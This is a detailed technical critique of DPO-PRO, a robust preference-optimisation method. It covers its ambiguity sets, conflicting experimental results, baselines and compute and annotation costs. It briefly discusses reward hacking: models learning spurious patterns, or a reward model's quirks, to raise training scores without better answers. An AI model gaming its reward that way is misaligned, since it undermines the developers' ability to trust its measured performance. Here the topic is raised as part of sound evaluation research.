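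DPO-PRO also lets the adversary move every label against the model at once. Suppose 1,000 pairs each have a label of 0.6 in favour of the longer response, based on ten independent votes. Ten votes are weak evidence about any single pair, but all 10,000 together leave no real doubt that annotators mildly prefer longer responses. At a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO still gives every pair a margin of zero. This is reasonable if the annotators share a bias, since more votes would repeat it. If their errors are independent, DPO-PRO discards a well-established preference. Kim and colleagues' claim that more data will not resolve label noise therefore holds for shared bias but not for independent errors, which average out across similar pairs.

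### Is a smaller set less cautious?

At the same radius, every distribution in DPO-PRO's ambiguity set also belongs to the joint set. For the KL divergence, this follows from the chain rule, which splits the divergence between two joint distributions into two parts:

KL(everything) = KL(prompts and responses) + average KL(labels, given the prompts and responses)

If prompts and responses stay as observed, the first part of the sum is zero. The total divergence is then the average of the label divergences, so if each of those is at most ρ, the whole distribution lies within the joint set. The chi-squared divergence does not split into such a sum in general, but it also equals the average over the labels when prompts and responses stay fixed. The joint set therefore contains every distribution allowed when only the labels can change, so its worst case is at least as bad for every policy.

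The formula for the penalty on uneven losses shows where the difference comes from. Away from the limits, with m as the average loss, the two chi-squared worst cases are

joint set: m + √ρ × √(V + average of q(1 − q)h²)

preference-only set: m + √ρ × average of √(q(1 − q))|h|

Here V is the variance of the expected loss across pairs. The joint adversary can exploit V by giving more weight to difficult pairs. It can also concentrate its budget on the labels where it does the most harm, while DPO-PRO's adversary has a separate budget for each pair.

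Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is "significantly less conservative" than earlier ones. But a milder worst case doesn't guarantee a lower loss on the observed data, which is what conservatism measures. Consider a dataset in which half the pairs have a label of 0.95 and the other half have a weaker label. Each pair's margin can move freely, the labels are exactly right, and both methods use a chi-squared radius of 0.1. Minimising the two formulas gives these results:

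| Label on the weaker half | Conservatism, joint set | Conservatism, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.037 |

DPO-PRO is less conservative if the weaker pairs are exact ties, because it loses nothing by ignoring them. With a label of 0.6, the two methods are equally conservative, although the worst-case loss is 0.57 for the joint set and 0.53 for DPO-PRO. With a label of 0.65, DPO-PRO is more conservative, because it sets the weaker pairs' margin to zero while the joint method leaves them a margin of 0.36. A small margin adds little to the spread of losses across the whole dataset, so the joint adversary gains little from it, but DPO-PRO penalises each margin separately.

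Even comparing worst cases requires equal radii and the same distance measure. For the margins that ordinary DPO reaches when the weaker label is 0.6, a preference-only radius of 0.16 gives the same worst-case loss as a joint radius of 0.1. Developers usually tune each method separately, and the settings are hard to compare because KLDPO fixes a temperature, while WDPO measures distance between embeddings. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the protection depends on the ambiguity set itself, not only on its radius.

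Evidence from outside language modelling favours the narrower set when only the outcomes shift. Wang, Ren and colleagues compared their method with an adapted joint method on simulated data. With 19,500 examples and a KL radius of 0.1, their method had a worst-case reward of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for the joint method. Their method maximises this quantity, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. When they instead shifted the reward distributions at random, the worst rewards were much closer, at 0.217 for their method and 0.202 for the joint method.

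### Binary labels

If q is 0 or 1, q(1 − q) is zero and the adversary cannot move the label, so DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues present this as a natural way to handle both binary and soft labels, treating binary labels as ground truth.

The result is odd if the binary label is a single vote. One vote is weaker evidence than nine votes out of ten, but DPO-PRO penalises only the pair with the nine-to-one split. It doesn't penalise unanimous votes, however few there are. In the public health task, Kim and colleagues asked a model judge about each pair ten times. At a radius of 0.1, the best margin is 0 for six votes out of ten, 0.22 for seven, 0.72 for eight and 1.42 for nine. There is no finite best margin for ten out of ten, so one changed answer from the judge can determine whether the margin has a finite optimum.

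Kim and colleagues suggest label smoothing for developers who want protection with binary labels, so that 1 becomes 1 − ε and 0 becomes ε. Every pair then has the same penalty coefficient, so the method can no longer distinguish doubtful labels from clear ones. With ε at 0.05 and a radius of 0.1, every pair has a best margin of 2.00. If the model orders a pair as labelled, the loss equals that of cDPO with an error rate of 0.119. If it orders the pair the other way, the adversary raises the label to 1, and the loss equals that of ordinary DPO.

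### Other distances

The chi-squared divergence is convenient because it gives p̂ directly. Kim and colleagues note that a KL set would also work, with p̂ as the solution of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = ρ

A computer can solve this quickly for each pair. The same value of ρ allows a larger change under KL than under chi-squared, because the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence for small changes. For a label of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1, the best margin is 0.43 with the KL set and 0.72 with the chi-squared set. Halving the KL radius makes the margins similar for moderate labels, but the KL set still gives smaller margins for strong labels. For a label of 0.99, the margin is 2.84 with the halved KL radius and 3.14 with the chi-squared set. Binary labels remain fixed under either distance.

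Total variation does allow the adversary to change a binary label. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use a Wasserstein distance that charges 1 for a reversed label, which for a two-valued label is the same as total variation. The adversary can reverse each label with a probability of up to ρ. With h as the margin in favour of the labelled response, the loss becomes

−log σ(h) + ρ × max(h, 0)

The best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ) when the radius ρ is below one half, and zero when it is one half or more. For example, a radius of 0.05 gives a best margin of 2.94. This loss matches cDPO on pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the label, and DPO on all other pairs, so DPO-PRO with the smoothed labels above is the same method with a radius of 0.119.

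In TPO, Jian and Yang also keep the responses fixed, but they give prompts and labels separate ambiguity sets, each with its own radius. A developer can therefore guard against new prompts without becoming more cautious about labels, or set the prompt radius to zero where Kim and colleagues' assumption holds.

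## What preference-only robustness costs in accuracy

In a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on general requests and on a public health task. On general requests, the largest radius they tried lowered the win rate on clean data by 3.4 points, according to a model judge. The same radius lowered it by almost 20 points on the public health task. A preprint of the companion paper repeats the experiment on general requests, and there DPO-PRO beats DPO on clean data. The results therefore conflict on whether this kind of caution lowers performance on clean data.

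### The UltraFeedback experiment

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 60,000 comparisons covering many kinds of request. Kim and colleagues call its labels human annotations, although the title of the paper that introduced the dataset includes the words "scaled AI feedback". They did not use these labels as the truth in any case. Eurus, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored both responses in each pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the two scores into a soft label q*. They then added errors at a flip rate α:

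q_α = (1 − α)q* + α(1 − q*)

A true label of 0.9 becomes 0.66 at a flip rate of 0.3 and 0.42 at a flip rate of 0.6. The training methods receive q_α but not α.

The model was Phi-3-mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters. It had two epochs of supervised fine-tuning, then one epoch of preference training with β at 0.25. Each trained model answered the evaluation prompts. A reward model, apparently Eurus again, scored the answers and compared them with the preferred responses in the dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged the same comparison, with the two responses presented in random order.

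| Measure and flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model win rate (%), α = 0 | 29.80 | 29.40 | 32.56 | 31.31 | 27.20 |
| Reward-model win rate (%), α = 0.3 | 28.23 | 29.14 | 27.76 | 27.70 | 27.04 |
| Reward-model win rate (%), α = 0.6 | 21.77 | 21.36 | 22.02 | 23.21 | 24.06 |
| Mean reward, α = 0 | 877 | 898 | 924 | 913 | 781 |
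| Mean reward, α = 0.3 | 729 | 754 | 713 | 695 | 656 |
| Mean reward, α = 0.6 | 400 | 419 | 447 | 500 | 499 |
| Judge win rate (%), α = 0 | 43.77 | 44.85 | 43.24 | 41.71 | 40.33 |
| Judge win rate (%), α = 0.3 | 36.19 | 38.84 | 35.17 | 33.33 | 33.54 |
| Judge win rate (%), α = 0.6 | 26.97 | 25.51 | 28.75 | 28.98 | 27.97 |

Without flips, the judge's scores show conservatism growing with the radius. DPO-PRO trails DPO by 0.5 points at a radius of 0.008, by 2.1 at 0.03 and by 3.4 at 0.1. On the reward model's scores, however, DPO-PRO beats DPO by 2.8 points at 0.008 and by 1.5 at 0.03, and trails only at 0.1, by 2.6.

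The GPT-4o-mini judge probably measures the loss in accuracy better than the Eurus reward model does. Eurus supplied the training labels, so a model can raise its Eurus score by learning the quirks of Eurus. GPT-4o-mini had no part in producing the labels, but it is a single model with its own biases, and no person rated any of the responses.

The workshop paper gives no error bars. The preprint used 2,000 evaluation samples, and if the workshop paper used as many, a judge win rate near 43% has a standard error of 1.1 points. The difference between two such rates then has a standard error of about 1.6 points if their errors are independent. A gap of 3.4 points is therefore probably a real difference between two particular trained models, while a gap of 0.5 is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and repeating the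 same method with the data in a different order would give a somewhat different model.

### With 30% of the labels flipped

Kim and colleagues write in the workshop paper that DPO-PRO "outperforms the baselines across all noise levels" on the reward-model measures, but their table contradicts this at a flip rate of 0.3. There, all three versions of DPO-PRO have a lower win rate and a lower mean reward than DPO, and Dr. DPO has the highest of both. Dr. DPO also ranks first on the judge's measure, with DPO second. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DPO-PRO tends to trail on the judge's measure when there is little noise.

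The theory predicts this ranking, because random flips already make the labels understate the true preferences, and DPO-PRO adds to the understatement. For a pair with a true label of 0.95, the ideal margin is 2.94. A flip rate of 0.3 lowers the label to 0.68. The target margin is then 0.75 when training on that soft label, and 0.13 under DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1. Dr. DPO instead enlarges the margins of the majority, which is correct in this case.

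The reward-model scores follow the predicted order of Dr. DPO, DPO, and then DPO-PRO from the smallest radius to the largest. The judge's scores do too, except that the two larger radii are swapped, with scores only 0.2 points apart. Most of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but the order is otherwise the same on all three measures.

A flip rate of 0.3 is also in the middle of the 20% to 40% range that ROPO cites for real preference data. DPO-PRO does worst relative to the alternatives at this rate, which would be the condition closest to practice if real errors were random.

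### With 60% of the labels flipped

The ranking reverses at a flip rate of 0.6, where all three versions of DPO-PRO beat both baselines on every measure. Their advantage on the reward model's win rate grows with the radius. This is the workshop paper's main evidence that DPO-PRO is robust, so the data used to train the models matters.

The formula for the noisy label becomes

q_α = 0.6 − 0.2q*

Every label now lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and every label other than 0.5 favours the wrong response. When the true preference is certain, the better response has a label of 0.4. Training on soft labels then aims for a margin of −0.41 on that pair, and no reweighting of such data could reveal that the labels are reversed.

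At a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO learns nothing from labels between 0.35 and 0.65. Every label in the dataset falls in that range, so the ideal solution is the model as it was before preference training. The smaller radii allow a little reversed learning. At 0.03, only pairs with a true label below 0.07 or above 0.93 have any effect, and the reversed margin is at most 0.06. At 0.008, the reversed margin is at most 0.23.

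The experiment therefore shows that learning nothing is better than learning reversed preferences. This has some value because a developer doesn't know when annotators and users want opposite things, and DPO-PRO automatically limits the harm when they do. But the result isn't evidence that DPO-PRO can extract sound preferences from noisy labels, because these labels contain no preferences that point the right way. Skipping preference training would do as well as the ideal solution at a radius of 0.1, and a developer who knew the flip rate could reverse the labels.

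The most useful comparison would be with Phi-3-mini's scores after supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, but Kim and colleagues do not report them. If training at a radius of 0.1 ended near its ideal solution, the scores in the last column for a flip rate of 0.6 estimate them: a win rate of 24.06%, a mean reward of 499 and a judge win rate of 27.97%.

On that estimate, clean preference data raised the judge win rate by 15.8 points for DPO and 12.4 points for DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1, so DPO-PRO lost 22% of the improvement. It lost 25% measured by mean reward and 45% measured by the reward model's win rate. These percentages describe the loss better than the raw gap of 3.4 points, which looks small until it is compared with DPO's own small gain. They are rough because training may have stopped some way from the ideal solution.

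### The same experiment with the opposite result

In a preprint of the companion paper on public health, Kim and colleagues report another UltraFeedback experiment with Phi-3-mini. It uses the same noise formula and the same listed values of β, the learning rate and the number of epochs, with flip rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The baselines include rDPO, and an appendix adds DPO-PRO with a radius of 0, which is DPO trained on soft labels.

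| Method | Win rate (%), α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | Mean reward, α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.2 | 17.9 | 21.5 | −21 | 256 | 426 |
| rDPO | 10.8 | 14.7 | 21.1 | −372 | −5 | 419 |
| Dr. DPO | 14.0 | 17.1 | 21.0 | −53 | 165 | 435 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0 | 15.3 | 18.6 | 21.1 | 106 | 274 | 446 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 218 | 346 | 496 |

The standard errors are just under 1 point for the win rates and between 30 and 38 for the mean rewards.

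In the preprint, DPO's win rate on clean labels is less than half of what the workshop paper reports for the same model and dataset. Noise lowers every method's score in the workshop paper but raises every score in the preprint. With clean labels, a radius of 0.1 scores 2.6 points below DPO in the workshop paper and 3.5 points above it in the preprint. Kim and colleagues do not explain what changed between the two. The change affected scores more than the choice of training method did, so differences of 2 or 3 points in either table warrant caution.

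Kim and colleagues were surprised that noise helped. Their explanation is that DPO on a fixed dataset is prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns spurious patterns that raise its training score without improving its answers, and that noise limits how well it can learn these patterns.

The rest of the table fits this explanation. rDPO, which increases margins most, scores worst with clean labels, and DPO-PRO, which increases them least, scores best. As the labels weaken, the mean rewards rise towards roughly 500, close to the 499 estimated above for a model that learned nothing. If Phi-3-mini earned about that much before preference training, every method in this table made it worse or at best left it unchanged, and DPO-PRO scored best because it changed the model least. Its negative conservatism would then be real but uninteresting, since a larger β or a shorter training run might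 have had the same effect.

In these experiments, DPO trains on binary labels and DPO-PRO on soft ones, so a direct comparison mixes the effect of soft labels with that of robustness. The row for a radius of 0 separates the two. With clean labels, soft labels account for 1.1 points of DPO-PRO's 3.5-point lead and the radius for the other 2.4. At a flip rate of 0.3, soft labels lower the win rate by 0.4 points and the radius raises it by 1.6. The workshop paper has no such row, so the costs calculated from it include any effect of soft labels.

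With Llama 3 8B in place of Phi-3-mini, noise again raised DPO's and DPO-PRO's scores. With clean labels, DPO-PRO led with 21.3%, against 18.8% for Dr. DPO and 18.5% for DPO. At a flip rate of 0.1, Dr. DPO led with 24.6%, against 23.7% for DPO-PRO. At 0.3, DPO-PRO led with 28.9%, against 26.1% for rDPO, the next best.

In another appendix, Kim and colleagues test what they call adversarial noise, which moves each label towards one half, and sometimes past it, by a random amount of up to α. When α is 0.3, a label above 0.8 stays above one half, so the noise weakens strong preferences without reversing them. DPO-PRO beat DPO by 5.1 points in this test, compared with 1.2 under ordinary flips. Weaker labels make DPO-PRO more cautious, so we would expect this result too in an experiment where learning less improves the score.

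### How soft were the soft labels?

The clean-label results have a further problem. DPO-PRO can only act on labels between 0 and 1, and Kim and colleagues computed q* by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to Eurus's scores, which turns a lead of 5 into a probability of 99.3% and a lead of 10 into 99.995%. The scores in this experiment are much further apart, since a standard error of 34 over 2,000 samples implies a standard deviation of about 1,500.

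Two responses to the same prompt will usually differ by less than that, but their label would be meaningfully soft only if they were within a few units of each other. Without rescaling, nearly every clean label would be 0 or 1, so the adversary could hardly move any of them and DPO-PRO would be almost the same method at every radius. The 5.4-point gap between the smallest and largest radius in the workshop paper would then be variation between training runs.

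Kim and colleagues don't mention rescaling the scores, but they may well have done so, because all three measures in the workshop paper decline steadily as the radius grows, which would be a coincidence if the radius had no effect. If they did rescale, the accuracy lost at a given radius depends on the scale they chose. A radius of 0.1 would reduce accuracy a lot if most labels were near 0.7, but only a little if most were near 0.99.

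### Deciding whom to phone

The public health task comes from ARMMAN, a nonprofit in India that phones mothers with recorded messages about preventive care. Health workers can also call some mothers themselves to keep them listening. The simulation has 2,100 mothers and 210 live calls a week. Each mother is either engaged with the programme or not, and moves between these states with probabilities that Kim and colleagues estimated from historical data.

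The language model turns a request such as "Prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a one-line reward function, and a standard planning method then uses that function to choose whom to call. For each mother, the method computes a Whittle index, which measures how much reward a call to her would add given her current state. Each week, the 210 mothers with the highest indices get a call.

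For each of 190 requests, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 candidate functions, and Kim and colleagues simulated the outcome of each. GPT-4o-mini then judged 50 pairs of candidates per request ten times each, giving 9,500 training pairs with soft labels. It later judged the trained models' functions against functions from the training data, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini. No health worker took part in the labelling or the scoring.

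These judgements are hard to make, as an example in the appendix shows. The goal in the example is to focus on highly educated mothers, and the judge sees the total reward that each of two candidate functions produced for each group. Mothers with a university degree account for 9.5% of the total under one function and 9.9% under the other. The judge picked the second function, but the figures hardly support a confident choice.

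Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on these data with a radius of 0.1. Both papers report the same win rates, and the preprint also gives their margins of error, which are about 2 points.

| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

On clean labels, DPO-PRO scores 19.7 points below DPO, by far the largest drop in any of these experiments. At a flip rate of 0.3, it scores 18.9 points above DPO. Taken at face value, these results show a large trade-off between protection and performance, and Kim and colleagues present them as evidence of robustness. The preprint also reports that, with noise, DPO-PRO beat the baselines in five of the eight request categories.

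DPO-PRO's win rate rises by 28.6 points when the labels get worse, whereas robustness would mean that it falls less than DPO's. Kim and colleagues comment on the change in ranking but not on this rise.

One possible reason is again that learning less helped. At a flip rate of 0.3, a unanimous verdict from the judge becomes a label of 0.7, for which DPO-PRO's best margin is 0.22. Nine votes out of ten give a best margin of 0.04, and any smaller majority gives 0. DPO-PRO should therefore have stayed close to its starting model, which would suggest that the starting model already had a win rate near 64% and that preference training reduced it.

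But this explanation doesn't fit the clean-label result. With clean labels, DPO-PRO treats unanimous pairs as DPO does and is more cautious only on split ones. We would expect it to score between the starting model and DPO, or between about 64% and 55%, but it scored 35.3%. The cause could be an unreported difference between the conditions or chance variation in training, which the 2-point errors probably do not cover. Telling these apart would require repeated training runs and a score for the starting model. Without them, neither the 20-point cost nor the 19-point benefit is a reliable estimate.

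The preprint also has one comparison scored with human-written reward functions, between DPO-PRO and the Decision-Language Model (DLM). DLM is an earlier system in which a language model repeatedly revises its reward function after seeing simulated results, which takes much longer at the time of use. DLM earned 6,073 and DPO-PRO 5,687, or 6% less. Kim and colleagues call the two comparable, and their win rates are close, at 35.5% and 32.2% with errors of 5 points each. But the gap in reward is about 2.7 standard errors, so DLM was probably better on the human-written reward functions. The comparison does not measure conservatism because it leaves out DPO.

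### Narrower readings of a request

Kim and colleagues illustrate DPO-PRO's caution with the functions that models wrote for two requests after training on noisy labels. In both, s is 1 if the mother is engaged and 0 if she isn't.

The first request is to prefer both young and elderly mothers. DPO's function adds to s a bonus of 3 for the two youngest age groups and the oldest, 2 for the three lowest levels of education, and 1 for the three lowest income groups. DPO-PRO's function leaves out the income bonus. The second request is to prioritise midday calls and mothers registered through an NGO. DPO's function gives NGO-registered mothers a bonus of 3 if they asked for calls between 10:30 and 12:30, and 2 if they asked for the slot starting at 12:30. DPO-PRO's function rewards only the later slot.

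Kim and colleagues argue that low education and low income are indirect signs of youth, and that DPO picked up such unusual interpretations from spurious correlations in the noisy data, while DPO-PRO kept to a narrower definition. This seems partly right for the first request, since nobody asked for poorer mothers, but DPO-PRO kept a bonus for low education, which nobody asked for either. The argument is less convincing for the second example. Noon falls in the earlier slot, so a health worker who asked for midday calls may well have wanted the mothers DPO-PRO leaves out.

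Taken literally, however, DPO's function and DPO-PRO's function both lead to the same calls as s alone, which ignores the request. A call can earn reward only by changing whether a mother is engaged. A young mother's 3-point bonus is added every week whether or not she is engaged or called, so it cancels out of her Whittle index. To give priority to young mothers, a function has to multiply s by a term for age, as in s × (1 + 3 × young), so that engaging a young mother is worth more than engaging an older one.

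If the printed functions are typical, part of the judge's verdict must depend on the functions' wording, the reported rewards or chance in the simulation, rather than on which mothers received calls. Two selected examples cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a narrower reading is different from a better allocation, and the win rates do not distinguish the two.

### The missing comparison with joint methods

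In the preprint's abstract, Kim and colleagues repeat the claim that DPO-PRO is significantly less conservative than earlier DRO-based methods. In the abstract of the version AAAI published in March 2026, they say more mildly that restricting the uncertainty to preferences avoids "unnecessary conservatism". Supporting either statement experimentally would require training WDPO or KLDPO on the same data and comparing the losses on clean labels. They did not run either method, so the claim rests on the argument about ambiguity sets, which holds for the worst case but not always for conservatism.

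They did run Dr. DPO, but it does not train against a worst case. Oddly, the appendices of both papers print its loss with the signs changed:

β′ log E[exp(loss/β′)]

This version favours pairs with high losses, as KLDPO does. If the experiments also used it, the columns labelled Dr. DPO contain the missing comparison, and the joint method was less conservative than DPO-PRO on clean UltraFeedback data, with judge scores of 44.85% for the joint method and at most 43.24% for DPO-PRO.

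The workshop results fit the original formula better. The original enlarges the majority's margins, which should help at a flip rate of 0.3 and hurt at 0.6. The baseline did beat DPO on all three measures at 0.3 and fell behind it on two of the three at 0.6. In the public health task, however, the baseline's scores moved in the same direction as DPO-PRO's, which supports the printed formula. The printed formula may be a mistake, and the released code should show which version was used.

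Jian and Yang come closest to a direct test. They also ran TPO with only its label protection switched on and tested this variant alongside WDPO. Like DPO-PRO, the variant restricts the uncertainty to the labels, but it starts from binary labels. The data come from an emotion benchmark in which a mixture of two reward functions determines the preferences, and a preference shift changes that mixture. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, predicts which response is preferred.

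| Test data | DPO | WDPO | TPO, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, average | 86.87% | 84.87% | 85.64% |
| No shift, worst group | 77.78% | 84.13% | 78.28% |
| Preference shift, average | 82.93% | 84.01% | 83.28% |
| Preference shift, worst group | 78.16% | 81.46% | 79.99% |

Without a shift, the label-only method loses 1.2 points of average accuracy and WDPO loses 2.0. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' claim, though the difference is small and the table has no error bars. Under a preference shift, WDPO gains 1.1 points over DPO and the label-only method gains 0.4. WDPO, the joint method, was more conservative but also gave more protection, even against the kind of shift a label-only set is designed for. This is surprising because WDPO as Xu and colleagues implemented it doesn't let the adversary change the labels. Its gradient penalty may simply have limited overfitting.

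WDPO's advantage did not carry over to Llama-3.2-1B, where it was less accurate than DPO both without a shift (87.53% against 88.75%) and with a preference shift (85.28% against 86.91%). Accuracy also understates the drawbacks of restricting uncertainty to the labels, because it does not capture the main one, smaller margins.

Jian and Yang also varied the label radius within the full TPO method and tested general ability on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each of three Llama models, they compared a radius of 0 with two positive values no larger than 0.05. The average score changed by at most 0.6 points. Instruction following improved in most cases, by up to 2.3 points, while competition mathematics fell in every case, by up to 1.6 points. At these radii the best margins are 2.9 or more, so the adversary is weak and we would expect only a small effect on accuracy.

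### Tests by other groups

No independent replication of DPO-PRO seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several newer papers test other methods on noisy labels but leave out DPO-PRO. *PLC-DPO* (2026) randomly swaps between 5% and 30% of the labels when training Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reports that its own method does best at every rate, followed by ROPO. Jian and Yang compare the full TPO method with rDPO and Dr. DPO on deliberately corrupted data. rDPO does best when the flips are random, as its design would suggest, but TPO overtakes the others at high corruption rates when an attacker flips the pairs with the widest reward gaps. They suggest that TPO's penalty on large margins may be the reason. DPO-PRO has a similar penalty and might show the same pattern.

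Random flips are a poor test of DPO-PRO because its rationale applies to shared biases rather than independent errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a better test, in which the chance of a flip depends on the length of the responses. The test uses the same model and data, Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic HH, as Wu and colleagues' original experiments on Dr. DPO.

| Reward accuracy (%) | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
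|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random flips | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random flips | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| DPO, length-dependent flips | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, length-dependent flips | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

Dr. DPO's scores under random flips match Wu and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, so they may be copied. The results for length-dependent flips are new, and much worse. When 40% of the labels are flipped depending on length, Dr. DPO does worse than guessing because it reinforces systematic errors, while DPO stays slightly above 50%.

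DPO-PRO should be more robust than Dr. DPO here if the bias makes its soft labels less certain, for instance because the judges disagree about length. If every judge shares the bias, the labels will be wrong but still close to 0 or 1, and DPO-PRO will hardly differ from DPO.

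## What robustness costs in computing and annotation

Among the methods that train against a worst case, only WDPO needs much more computation per training step than DPO. KLDPO and DPO-PRO, like Dr. DPO, add a few operations to losses that DPO computes anyway. Their drawbacks are biased weights for KLDPO and Dr. DPO, and soft labels for DPO-PRO. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report training times, so a comparison has to rely on counting operations.

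### WDPO's second gradient

A forward pass runs text through the model and takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A backward pass, which works out how the loss depends on each parameter, takes about twice as many. A DPO step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model being trained and a forward pass through the reference policy, which together take about as much computation as four forward passes.

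WDPO also penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the token embeddings. Computing that gradient takes a forward pass and a simplified backward pass, which carries the signal back to the embeddings without computing parameter gradients and takes about as much arithmetic as another forward pass. To shrink the penalty, training must also differentiate the length of this gradient with respect to the parameters. This means differentiating through both passes, which takes the equivalent of about two forward passes for each. With the reference policy, the total is equivalent to seven forward passes instead of four, or 75% more arithmetic. The Wasserstein version of DRO-REBEL has a similar penalty and should need a similar amount of extra arithmetic.

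Memory may be the tighter limit. In DPO, the GPU frees the intermediate results of the forward pass as the backward pass uses them, but in WDPO it has to keep them, together with those of the simplified backward pass, until the second differentiation is complete. Fused attention kernels save memory by never storing the full table of attention weights between tokens, but they often do not support a second differentiation.

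A rough estimate suggests that Xu and colleagues had little memory to spare for the 8B model. They used eight H100 GPUs, which usually have 80 GB of memory each, and split the gradients and optimizer state across them. If every GPU also held full copies of the model and the reference policy, and training updated all the weights, about 34 GB per GPU would remain. For one comparison with the prompt and both responses at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens each, the attention weights would take about 17 GB if the GPU had to store them, and their gradients would fill the rest. Xu and colleagues blame limited computing resources for the missing WDPO result at this size, but they do not say whether time or memory was the obstacle.

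Their GPT-2 experiment comes closest to a memory measurement. With texts of at most 68 tokens, WDPO could not process a batch of 64 comparisons at once on a 40 GB GPU, so they split each batch in two. They also split KLDPO's batches, but only to keep training consistent across methods.

### Cheap weights, biased gradients

KLDPO and Dr. DPO only need an exponential of each loss. When a batch is spread over several GPUs, KLDPO also has to collect the losses, but this adds at most 128 numbers per step to the billions of gradient values that the GPUs already exchange. Wu and colleagues say that Dr. DPO's one extra line of code has "negligible computational overhead". They give no timing, but the operation count supports their claim.

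The low computing overhead depends on an approximation. In the exact objectives, a comparison's weight is its exponential term divided by that term's average over the whole dataset. A training step sees only one batch, so the code divides by the batch average instead. Averaging over many steps does not remove the error, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. If a batch contains only one comparison, that comparison's weight is 1 whatever its loss, and both methods reduce to ordinary DPO.

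The bias can be large when the weights are concentrated on a few comparisons. Suppose one comparison in a thousand has a loss 0.03 above the rest, and KLDPO uses a temperature of 0.005. Each such comparison then counts 403 times as much as each of the others. Over the whole dataset, these comparisons should receive 29% of the weight. But most batches of 128 contain none of them, and a batch that contains one cannot give it more than 100% of the batch's weight. Averaged over batches, they receive only 9%. Small batches therefore weaken KLDPO's adversary, which reduces both its protection and its conservatism. Because the effect of a given temperature depends on batch size, a developer who changes the batch size to suit new hardware may also change how protective and conservative the method is.

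Small batches weaken Dr. DPO's discount on doubtful labels. Suppose the four losses used earlier, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.0, are equally common in a large dataset. Ordinary DPO gives the comparisons with the highest loss 25% of the total weight. At the default setting, Dr. DPO's exact weights give them 6%, but weights computed within batches of two give them 12%. This may have affected the experiments in which Kim and colleagues used Dr. DPO as a baseline, because each GPU processed two comparisons at a time. If the code computed weights within those batches, the baseline discounted doubtful labels less than the formula does.

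Larger batches reduce the bias, as does a running average of the exponentials over many steps. The average needs more data to settle when the weights are sharper. The sampling-error term in Wu and colleagues' bound contains the factor exp(R/β′), where R is the range of the log-likelihoods. When R is 2, this factor is about 7 at β′ = 1 and about 55 at β′ = 0.5.

DPO-PRO's gradient has no such bias. The formula for the worst label takes about ten operations per pair, while a training step for Phi-3-mini on a pair with 1,000 tokens takes more than 20 trillion. Kim and colleagues call this overhead negligible in both the workshop paper and the AAAI version without measuring it, and they are almost certainly right. cDPO, rDPO and TPO's label penalty add similarly little computation, since they too use only the margin. Kim and colleagues also complain that earlier robust methods require a lot of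 computation, which is fair for WDPO but not for KLDPO or Dr. DPO as people run them in practice. DPO-PRO's computational advantage over those two is its unbiased gradient rather than a faster training step.

### Paying for soft labels

DPO-PRO needs more annotation than DPO, because it reduces to DPO when every label is a single verdict. In the ARMMAN study, Kim and colleagues queried the judge ten times for each of the 9,500 pairs, or 95,000 times in total. DPO could have used one query per pair, so the soft labels required 85,500 extra queries.

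Building this dataset also took computing that had nothing to do with robustness. GPT-4o-mini wrote 3,800 candidate reward functions. For each one, the planner computed a Whittle index for each of 2,100 mothers in each of two states, about 16 million indices in all, and then simulated the calls. DPO would have needed the same candidates and simulations, because the judge bases even a single verdict on the simulated outcomes.

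The 95,000 queries probably cost about $12 in total, at GPT-4o-mini's launch price of $0.15 per million input tokens. The example prompt in the appendix is roughly 800 tokens long, and the judge's answer is one short sentence. Human judges would have cost far more, because each comparison involves two sets of 19 figures. Even at one minute per comparison, 95,000 judgements would take almost 1,600 hours.

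Kim and colleagues list several other ways to obtain soft labels. The table shows how much work each would take for the same 9,500 pairs.

| Source of the label | Work for 9,500 pairs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict from a judge | 9,500 queries | Not a soft label, so DPO-PRO reduces to DPO |
| Ten verdicts from a judge | 95,000 queries | Standard error of up to 0.16 |
| A numerical score from a judge | 9,500 queries | The score may not match how often the judge would choose each response |
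| The judge's token probabilities | 9,500 queries | Requires access to the probabilities |
| A reward model | 3,800 scores | Requires a reward model suited to the task, with well-scaled scores |
| Ten human votes | 95,000 judgements | Price |

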